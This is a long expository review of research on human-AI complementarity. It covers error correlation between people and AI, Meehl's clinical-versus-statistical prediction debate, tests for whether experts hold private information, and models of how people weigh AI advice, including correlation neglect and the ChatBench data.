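Both partners are calibrated. The person and the AI each give a 0.4 probability of disease to five patients, two of whom have it, and 0.7 to ten, seven of whom have it. Each is right about 19 patients alone. A team that follows the more confident partner is right about only 18, because it answers yes for all six healthy patients. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55 for those patients, which leads to the same six mistakes.

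The table contains enough information for a perfect score. Whenever one partner gives 0.4 and the other gives 0.7, the patient is healthy. But a team can know this only if it has seen how the two probabilities and the truth vary together. When a partner gives 0.7, the patient is sick 70% of the time overall, but never when the other partner gives 0.4.

The theorem shows that no rule of this kind can be trusted everywhere without further knowledge, but it does not rule out complementarity in a particular hospital. Peng and colleagues describe several ways round it. One partner can be in charge and defer only when the other gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, since a calibrated agent is never wrong when it is completely certain. Independent judgments also help, as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each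 is right more often than not. But a person and an AI do not necessarily err independently. The most practical remedy is to use past cases to learn when each partner tends to be right given the other's judgment, as deferral algorithms do.

A team can also use information about the case that the two probabilities leave out. For example, a doctor surprised by the AI's answer can look at the scan again. For this reason, the final decision in Campagner and colleagues' framework depends on the details of the case as well as on the two answers.

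The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions on which every error counts the same. Under squared error, averaging the probabilities always does at least as well as the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

### Error correlation

The opportunity to beat the AI also depends on how correlated the person's errors are with the AI's. In the first table of 100 cases, the person was wrong in a quarter of all cases and in a quarter of the 20 cases the AI got wrong, so their errors were uncorrelated. The person could therefore correct 15 of the AI's errors. If the person had been equally accurate overall but wrong in all 20 of those cases, they could have corrected none.

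When the team averages numbers, the amount of correlation it can tolerate depends on how evenly matched the partners are. Suppose neither partner is biased, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of s, the person's errors a larger one of S, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the person gets weight w, the team's mean squared error is

(1 − w)²s² + 2w(1 − w)ρsS + w²S².

Giving the person a little weight reduces the combined error exactly when the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is lower than the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's. The correlation must be below 0.5 if the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's, and below 0.1 if they are a tenth as large.

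Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found a similar trade-off when people and image-recognition programs classified 4,800 distorted pictures. They asked whether a person paired with a program would beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, not whether the mixed pair would beat each partner alone. The correlation between a person's and a program's underlying scores for the possible labels was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Mixed pairs beat both other kinds of pair only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. A lower correlation would allow a larger gap in accuracy, but a large enough gap would rule out a win even with no correlation.

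Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Choosing perfectly between a person's answer and a model's would also have scored higher (78.1% to 79.1%) than choosing perfectly between the two models' answers (74.9%).

Low correlation between errors is useful only if the team can tell whose answer to prefer. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models to pick a study's real abstract over one with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the scientists, but adding a scientist improved every team of models. The scientists and the models found different questions hard,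 and both were more often right when they were more confident. When the researchers removed confidence from the calculation, the advantage of adding a scientist was no longer reliable. Their method used cases with known answers to learn how much weight to give each partner, which is the kind of information that the no-free-lunch theorem excludes. They also avoided the most accurate models available, because a large gap in accuracy might have prevented complementarity.

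A team can outperform both partners even when their errors are somewhat correlated. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which both partners do worse on the same type of case, as they might with blurred scans, and the team still beats both. In their model, this depends on the performance gap between the partners varying across types of case, and on the team adjusting how much weight it gives each partner to match.

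Correlation is a bigger obstacle when the person doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows only that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum covariance, δ, with the truth. If the forecaster knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the forecaster can guarantee an improvement over working alone only if

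γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's own signal that is noise),

where γ is the largest covariance that the two partners' errors might have. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, this always holds. If they are positively correlated, the AI must be more informative or the person less precise. The guarantee concerns only augmentation, since the comparison is with the person alone.

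Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The errors had a correlation of 0.963 on a set of questions about future events and 0.216 on the results of social science experiments. The higher figure may reflect something unusual about that dataset, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that asked for different or contrarian reasoning, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

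People may also fail to allow for correlation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this error, called correlation neglect, as counting shared evidence twice.

The correlation between human and AI errors can change once people see the AI's answers. Shi and colleagues gave some participants three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong alone, committees without this help were right 36.7% of the time, and committees with it 20.6%. On questions that Sonnet got right, the help raised accuracy by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it). The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, but a second form of help, based on Gemini, produced the same pattern. A joint correctness table made from separate answers can therefore overstate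 how many of the AI's errors people will correct when they work with it.

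## Human judgment, statistical formulas and information the model lacks

When a person is right and a model is wrong, the person may have had evidence the model lacked, or may just have guessed differently. Psychologists argued over this long before modern AI, as part of a debate about whether experts or simple formulas better predict how patients and students will fare.

### The dispute over clinical prediction

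In clinical prediction, an expert forms an overall judgment from the facts of a case. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule, such as an equation, combines the facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By 1954, about 20 studies had tested both methods, and the statistical method did as well or better in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in *Science* in 1989, when nearly 100 studies had compared the methods.

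*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known comparison, pooled 136 studies and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, statistical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with no substantial difference in the rest. Meehl later put the experts' share at no more than 5%, in a preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

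The pattern held across different kinds of judges and levels of experience. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews. This is surprising if experts learn from interviews what a formula misses. One possible reason is that interviews also supply vivid details that are irrelevant to the outcome.

### Why simple formulas win

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that experts are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In a study by Einhorn, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated each case's overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did predict survival.

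The formulas in this debate are mostly linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

A "proper" model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes. An "improper" model gets its weights some other way. They may be equal, or random with signs chosen so that each fact counts in the right direction. They may also come from a model of a judge, which is fitted to the judge's answers instead of the outcomes. Dawes compared these methods on several tasks. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes.

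| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the average judge on all four tasks. The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same facts give similar answers. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. A formula's consistency in applying the same weights to every case matters more. Fitted weights did worse than equal weights on three of the tasks because small samples give unstable estimates. Dawes recommended at least 15 to 20 cases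 for each fact in the model.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The judges' 0.19 for faculty ratings, for example, is based on only 23 students, because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale from year to year.

### Models of judges

A model fitted only to a judge's answers can outperform the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained when this should happen and tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed neurosis or psychosis from personality tests. For 26 of them, the model was more accurate.

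The explanation is that each judgment has two parts, one that follows the judge's usual weighting of the facts and a residual that does not. The judge's correlation with the outcome is

r(judge) = R × r(model) + √(1 − R²) × r(residual),

where R is the correlation between the judge and the model of the judge, and r(model) and r(residual) are the correlations of the two parts with the outcome. Suppose R is 0.8 and r(model) is 0.30. If the residual is pure noise, the judge scores 0.24 and loses to the model. To beat it, the judge needs a residual that correlates with the outcome at more than 0.10.

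If the residual's correlation is 0.05, the judge scores 0.27, which is still worse than the model. But the residual contains some information that could improve the model's predictions, so a person can predict less accurately than a formula and still know something useful that the formula leaves out.

Dawes knew of one published exception to Goldberg's result. Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They judged 74% of the firms correctly, and models of their judgments got 72% right. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72% of the models beat the loan officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone predicted the outcome correctly for 80% of the firms.

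### The broken leg

Dawes found no study in which experts did better than formulas when both used the same recorded facts. This does not settle whether experts do better when they have information the formula lacks.

In Meehl's example, a formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are so rare that none appeared in the data behind the formula. Anyone who knows about the injury can still tell that the prediction no longer holds, because people with serious injuries tend to stay at home.

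A formula can still be better overall when such cases occur. Campagner and colleagues define "Meehl's postulate" as the condition that the algorithm beats the person both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. Their broken-leg condition, which can hold at the same time, is that the person is sometimes right when the algorithm misses a disease and sometimes right when it raises a false alarm.

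An override needs strong evidence, however, because an accurate formula leaves few errors to correct. If the formula is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, overriding it because of a clue reduces errors only if the clue is more than nine times as common among the formula's errors as among its right answers. A broken leg easily meets this threshold. A weaker clue, such as the professor looking tired, might turn up in 40% of the errors and 20% of the right answers. Overriding the formula whenever the professor looked tired would correct four errors and create 18 new ones, even though the clue is informative.

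### Why people override too often

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Dawes suggests this happens partly because people remember striking cases in which a formula failed, such as someone with unremarkable test scores who earned an advanced degree. Some judgments also make themselves come true. A waiter who expects a poor tip may give worse service and then receive one, which seems to confirm the judgment.

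People may also expect too much of prediction. One formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with students' later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's. A dean dismissed the formula, saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variation and the committee 4%, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. A hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better.

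### Adjusting and averaging forecasts

Companies often let planners adjust a computer's sales forecasts. Fildes and colleagues studied these adjustments at four supply-chain companies in 2009. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* summarises their results: small adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate, and larger ones tended to improve them. This is probably because planners make large changes when they have learned something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they only think a number looks wrong. If so, telling planners to make bigger adjustments would not help, because it would give them no new information.

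Another way to use a manager's knowledge is to average the manager's forecast with the model's. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch tested this in five business forecasting settings and found that the combination beat either alone. They recommended weighting the model and the manager equally. Averaging halves both the damage when a manager changes a forecast without good reason and the benefit when the manager knows something decisive, so it suits routine forecasts better than broken-leg cases.

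### A test for private information

Comparing accuracy cannot show whether a person has private information, meaning relevant evidence that the AI lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two facts, X and U, plus chance:

Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm makes good use of X but has no access to U. The expert sees both X and U but notes only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, but the expert's judgment still contains information about U that no algorithm limited to X could supply.

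They test whether, among cases with the same X, the expert's judgments still predict the outcomes. They pair cases with identical inputs to the algorithm, swap the expert's two judgments within randomly chosen pairs, and check whether the errors increase. If the expert knows nothing beyond X, swapping should not change the errors on average.

This example has four pairs of emergency patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical recorded data. A decision is right if the doctor admits a patient who turns out to be seriously ill or discharges one who does not.

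| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Errors | Errors after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | admitted, ill | discharged, well | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | discharged, ill | admitted, well | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | admitted, ill | admitted, well | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | admitted, well | discharged, well | 1 | 1 |

Only the first two pairs are informative, because in each the doctor treated the two patients differently and their outcomes differed. Pair 1 is evidence that the doctor knew something more, and pair 2 is evidence against it. If the doctor had no private information, each informative pair would be equally likely to be evidence for or against it.

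Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to three hospitals. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had a serious outcome. A serious outcome meant an urgent procedure, death within 30 days or, for those sent home, readmission within 30 days. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

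The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 100 identical pairs, six were informative, and five of those favoured the doctors. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, or about 6% if matching the doctors' result counts as half, as it does in the test. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 favoured the doctors and two went against them, which is very unlikely to be chance. Alur and colleagues suggest that a doctor might know, for example, that a patient takes blood-thinning drugs. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but they are not part of the score and may not be in the patient's record.

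### From detecting information to using it

Identical cases are hard to find when an algorithm uses many facts or an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of cases that are "algorithmically indistinguishable". Within such a group, no algorithm in a chosen class makes predictions that have more than a tiny covariance, α, with the outcome. They prove that a simple formula based on the person's judgment then satisfies

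squared error with the judgment ≤ squared error of any algorithm in the class − 4C² + 2α,

where C is the covariance between the person's judgment and the outcome within the group.

For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor admits 70% of the ill and 50% of the well. C is then 0.05, so if α is zero, using the doctor's decisions lowers squared error by at least 0.01. The error without them is 0.25, so the guaranteed improvement is only 4%, even though the doctor admits ill patients clearly more often than well ones.

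This helps explain the results of *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), which returned to the bleeding patients and sorted them into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. Doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, but adding the decisions lowered squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The doctors' information was most useful in one of the seven groups. A policy that left only that group to doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions lowered the admission rate among patients without a serious outcome from 77% to 54%. But it caught only 97.4% of serious cases, below the 99% that clinical guidelines require.

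### Noise, bias and other explanations

Much of what looks like expert insight may be noise. Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg and colleagues modelled how New York judges decided whom to release before trial. As in Goldberg's study, the model of the judges did better than the judges themselves. The other information the judges had in court seems to have made their decisions worse on the whole.

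Noise explains why experts lose to formulas, but not why the emergency doctors passed the test. A judge's mood after a football match does not predict which of two similar defendants will reoffend, so a judge swayed by it would be right in about half the informative pairs. A positive result requires something related to both the judgment and the outcome.

In the hospital data, the decision to admit a patient could itself affect the recorded outcome. An admitted patient may receive an urgent procedure, which counts as a serious outcome, while a similar patient sent home may recover without one. The pair would then count in the doctor's favour even if the doctor had no extra information. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting readmissions and deaths after discharge, and they point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. But the data still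 don't record bleeds that stop on their own at home.

The extra information may also have been in the records already. The score groups blood measurements into bands, so two patients with identical inputs can have different readings. A doctor can see those readings, and a better algorithm could use them. Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

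Shared bias is harder to rule out when experts also supply the correct answers. Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight AI models on 500 chest X-rays, looking for collapsed lung tissue. On average, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. Every model reported a collapse on 148 of the images (29.6%). In that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients and identified 84% of those with a collapse. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they could not have used private information about the patients. They may have been better at reading these images, but the correct answers were the majority votes of five other radiologists, so some of their advantage could come from habits that radiologists share and the models lack.

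### When AI can read the record

A finding that human judgment adds information depends on which algorithms the test allows and what data they receive. Doctors' judgments may add information to a nine-item score but not to a model that reads the whole record. To check a particular AI, researchers can group cases by its output and see whether human judgments still predict outcomes within each group. They need to repeat the check when the model or its data change.

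AI can now use some of the context that formulas used to leave to people. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a standard ordering formula had a profit score of 0.445 across 1,320 simulated inventory problems. When the language model Gemini 3 Flash could see the formula's recommendation and override it, the score rose to 0.538. The model used product descriptions and dates, for example to anticipate seasonal demand for swimwear.

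In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people still improved on the formula and language model. The two together scored 0.482, and participants who saw their recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.534. These participants helped most when the model failed to notice that an order had gone missing. The model had the same order history, so this was a difference in capability, and a better model might remove it. Participants who could only give the system general guidance every four rounds scored 0.464, no better than the system alone.

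Information is likely to stay private longer if nobody has recorded it, for example when a patient mentions a new drug on the way out or a manager hears that a customer is about to leave. An AI that listens to the conversation could pick up the mention of the drug, but it would still need the doctor if the patient only mentions it because the doctor thinks to ask.

The test can also miss a person's contribution when the AI reads what that person wrote. Alur and colleagues treat a doctor's free-form notes as a kind of human judgment that an algorithm can learn from. If an AI uses the notes well, the doctor's final decision may add nothing to the AI's prediction, even though much of the evidence came from the doctor. A hospital could then automate the final decision without losing accuracy, but only if a doctor still examined the patient and wrote the notes.

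## Averaging two judgments versus giving a person advice

There are two main ways to combine a person's judgment and an AI's into one decision. In aggregation, a fixed statistical rule combines them, and the person need not see the AI's answer. In advice-taking, the person sees the AI's output and then decides. A hospital that records a radiologist's reading and a program's score separately and puts both into an equation is using aggregation. If the radiologist sees the score before writing the diagnosis, the hospital is using advice-taking. Almost all the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis used advice-taking, so the poor average result for human-AI teams applies mostly to that method.

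### Combining labels and confidence with a formula

Steyvers and colleagues developed a rule for combining judgments on a task with 16 possible answers. They took 1,200 photographs of objects such as bears, ovens and boats from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and distorted each at four levels of noise. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-16H, contains 28,997 answers from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs classified the same pictures.

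A program gives a probability for each of the 16 labels, while a person gives one label and a rough level of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' model therefore assumes that the person and the program each have a hidden score for every label. Scores are higher on average for the correct label, and the person's scores are correlated with the program's. The person usually names the label with the highest score, and is more likely to report high confidence when that score is high. The researchers fitted the model to pictures with known answers, then used Bayes' rule to estimate the correct labels of other pictures.

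In a simplified example that ignores the correlation, a program gives a blurred picture a 50% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. In past cases, the person answered "dog" for 60% of the dogs and 10% of the cats. If the person now says "dog", the rule multiplies 0.5 by 0.1 for the cat and 0.4 by 0.6 for the dog, which gives 0.05 and 0.24, so the combined answer is "dog". If the program had instead given 95% to the cat and 4% to the dog, the results would be 0.095 and 0.024, and the combined answer would be "cat" even though the person said "dog". A person who is less accurate than the program overall can improve the result this way, because their answer matters most where the program is nearly undecided.

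Steyvers and colleagues also derive a formula for how accurate a pair will be. If the two partners' scores are equally noisy, it can take this form:

(strength of the pair)² = m² + (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²).

Here m is the program's strength, the number of standard deviations by which its average score for the correct label exceeds its average for the others. The person's strength is h, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. The last term is never negative, so a weaker person cannot make the pair worse than the program alone if the rule uses the right weights. With a correlation of 0.4 and a program of strength 2, the pair's strength is 2.14 if the person's strength is 1.5, but only 2.01 if it is 1. The rule has to learn the weights from past cases because no fixed rule is safe in every setting.

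Combining the two judgments was more accurate when the rule also used confidence. On the noisiest pictures, a rule that used only the person's and the program's labels was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, while adding the program's instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both, and correcting for each partner's typical mistakes on particular labels, raised accuracy to 74.8%.

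Yáñez and colleagues later replaced the Bayesian model with logistic regression, which multiplies each partner's answer by a weight and by that partner's confidence. Their method runs in seconds and was more accurate than the Bayesian model on the same pictures. At the highest noise level, where most of the programs were more accurate than people, adding a person improved every team of one or two programs. But leaving out confidence made no difference to the mixed teams, partly because the programs gave high probabilities to most of their answers, right or wrong. The benefit of collecting confidence therefore depends on the method and on whether confidence is higher for right answers.

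### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists study advice-taking by asking people for a numerical estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. The usual measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first values a house at $200,000, sees an AI's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $240,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). In experiments, people give advice an average weight of about 0.4. If the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, so people tend to give their own view too much weight.

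This tendency does more harm when the adviser is better. Suppose a person's errors are typically $20,000 and an AI's are $10,000, and the errors are independent and unbiased. The best weight on the AI is 0.8, which reduces the typical error to about $8,900. A weight of 0.4 gives about $12,600, which is much better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the weight has to be between 0.6 and 1. A person who gives every adviser a weight of 0.4 would get augmentation from this AI but not complementarity.

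One explanation for this tendency, which Yaniv (2012) describes, is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for someone else's. People also give roughly the same total weight to others' opinions whether they receive two or eight, which wastes much of the extra information. An AI might reduce the first problem by explaining its answer, though the pooled experiments showed no general benefit from explanations.

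The average of 0.4 also combines different strategies. Some people move part of the way towards the advice, while others either keep their first estimate or adopt the advice completely. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites earlier work in which taking a simple average of the two estimates usually gave a more accurate result than trying to pick the better one. Picking the better estimate takes skill, whereas averaging helps whenever the two errors are in opposite directions.

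People might use advice badly only because they don't know how good the adviser is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026). Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and each worked with seven artificial advisers. One adviser performed just like the participant, and the others differed in accuracy, average confidence, or how well their confidence tracked whether they were right. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial. In a second experiment, they also received a description of their own and the adviser's accuracy and confidence.

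The researchers compared each final answer with the best one that a Bayesian calculation could reach from the same information. Participants relied more on better advisers, and this generally helped them. But they gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, even when they had the descriptions. Their answers fell furthest short of the Bayesian ones when they had the better advisers. Telling people how accurate an AI is may therefore not be enough to make them use it well.

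There is some evidence that people notice what an adviser can add. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes findings that people use AI advice more when it complements their own expertise, although they don't always trust it more.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between two sources should raise a person's confidence more when the sources have separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones. If only one of them has examined the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5%. Treating those two flags as independent is called correlation neglect.

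*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. In such cases, the software could show its uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other evidence.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this for yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely at the start. (Kong and Lyu are also among the six researchers at MIT and Northwestern University behind the earlier framework.) The evidence consists of many small cues, such as a shadow on a scan or a detail in the patient's history. The person has some of the cues and the AI has some, and they may share a few. Each cue has a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the cue favours yes and negative if it favours no:

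log-likelihood ratio = log(probability of the cue if the answer is yes / probability of the cue if the answer is no).

Each partner adds up the ratios of its own cues and answers yes if the total is positive. The total for the person is ℓ_H and the total for the AI is ℓ_A. A partner's capability, τ, is proportional to how many cues it has. If the answer is yes, its total has a mean of τ and a variance of 2τ, and if the answer is no, the mean is −τ. Its accuracy alone is therefore

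Φ(√(τ/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

Two further numbers describe how the person combines the evidence. Awareness, α, is how much of the overlap the person allows for, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Trust, β, multiplies the weight on the AI's total, and 1 is normal trust. With full correlation neglect (α = 0) and normal trust, the person simply decides by the sign of ℓ_H + ℓ_A. The team's accuracy is then

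Φ( (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A)) ).

The term 2λτ_A is there because the shared cues count twice, and so does any misleading noise in them.

The table works through three cases with τ_H = 1, where the person alone is right 76.0% of the time. The "half trust" column is for a person who ignores the overlap but gives the AI half the normal weight, and the last column uses the best possible weights.

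| Overlap λ | AI capability τ_A | AI alone | Team, normal trust | Team, half trust | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 84.1% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 85.7% |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 91.0% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 67.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |

In the first row, the formula gives Φ(3/√8), or 85.6%, so the team beats both partners even though the person double-counts. Double-counting lowers the team's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. In the second row, the better AI makes the team more accurate, but the AI alone is now about one percentage point more accurate than the team. The AI alone overtakes the team when τ_A is about 2.7, at which point the AI is right 88% of the time.

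The overlap of 0.25 is a share of the AI's evidence, so it can still cover most of the person's. In the second row, the shared cues amount to 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.9, which is 90% of what the person knows. The person has almost nothing to add, and even the best weights improve on the AI by less than a tenth of a point.

The third row shows that AI advice can make a person less accurate. The person already knows most of this weak AI's evidence, and the little it adds does not make up for counting the rest twice. Accuracy falls slightly, from 76.0% to 75.6%, whereas advice would never harm a person who used the evidence properly. At this overlap, the AI helps only if its capability is above 0.6, which means being right at least 71% of the time on its own.

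### When low trust helps

A person who double-counts gives the shared evidence too much weight. Trusting the AI less reduces this error, even if the person doesn't know about the overlap. In the third row of the table, half trust raises accuracy from 75.6% to 76.2%, slightly above what the person scores alone. Accuracy in that row peaks at 76.3%, with trust at about 0.3.

With a strong AI, low trust instead hurts the team. In the first row, half trust lowers the team's accuracy to exactly that of the AI, so there is no complementarity. The best trust in that case for a person who ignores overlap is 1.5, above the normal level. The shared cues make up half of the person's evidence but only a quarter of the AI's, so the person should give relatively less weight to their own view.

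Kong and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when people neglect the overlap completely. The more people trust an AI, the more capable it has to be before it helps them, and before it beats the team. Training people to trust an AI more could therefore help if the system is strong but do harm if it is weak and repeats what they know.

### The ChatBench data

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker used either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, the same 2024 models that Riedl and Weidmann studied. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from the 315 workers who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's recommended option and gave a final answer.

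Help from the AI raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, a gain of 21 points. Whether the team also beat the AI depended on which AI it was:

| AI | AI's accuracy | Team's accuracy | Team right, AI wrong | Team wrong, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 51 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 74 | 66 |

GPT-4o did better without the workers, who introduced more errors than they corrected. The Llama teams' small advantage could easily be due to chance.

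Riedl and Weidmann, by contrast, found that teams beat GPT-4o, which scored only 71% alone in their data. Much of the difference probably comes from the AI score used as the baseline. Kong and colleagues left out conversations in which the AI made no definite recommendation. They scored the AI on what it recommended to the worker, so its score may include some benefit from the worker's questions.

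Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI only 0.285 of the rational weight, with an interval from 0.246 to 0.322. Workers still followed GPT-4o 70% of the time when they disagreed with it, because the weight applies to the AI's log-odds, which were often very large. When the AI was right in every test run of a question, its log-odds were 5.3, equivalent to 99.5% certainty. A quarter of that is about as strong as the evidence from a worker who felt "very confident", since such workers were right 79% of the time.

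The rational benchmark is also demanding, because it uses the AI's accuracy over as many as 50 runs of the same question, a record the workers never saw. Some of what the model counts as too little trust may be reasonable caution from people who could not tell how reliable the AI was on a particular question.

The data are much less informative about correlation neglect. One method puts workers' awareness of the overlap at 0.315 and another at 1, which would mean no neglect. Kong and colleagues reject only the case in which workers ignore the overlap completely. Their preferred estimates of the overlap are low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little evidence to double-count. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. These figures are rough because they rely on how hard each question was for people in general, not on what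 each worker knew. The other method gives overlaps of 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, which reverses their order.

### Whether automation has to win

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* concludes that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The argument splits the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

gain from assistance = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly.

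With perfect use, the second part is zero, so the team is at least as good as either partner. With correlation neglect, the AI alone does better than the team once its capability passes a certain level. That paper considers numerical estimates under squared error, where high overlap is even more damaging. If the person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, no AI can produce complementarity once the overlap exceeds 0.75. In the later yes-or-no model, the range of AIs that produce complementarity shrinks as overlap rises but disappears only when the overlap reaches 1.

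Both versions reach this conclusion by holding the overlap fixed as the AI improves. If the person always has a quarter of the AI's cues, an AI with four times the person's evidence must have all of the person's evidence. A fixed overlap may be a fair description when both work from the same records, but it does not fit when a doctor examines the patient and the AI never learns what the doctor saw and felt. As the AI gains other evidence, the doctor has a smaller share of the AI's evidence, and the overlap falls.

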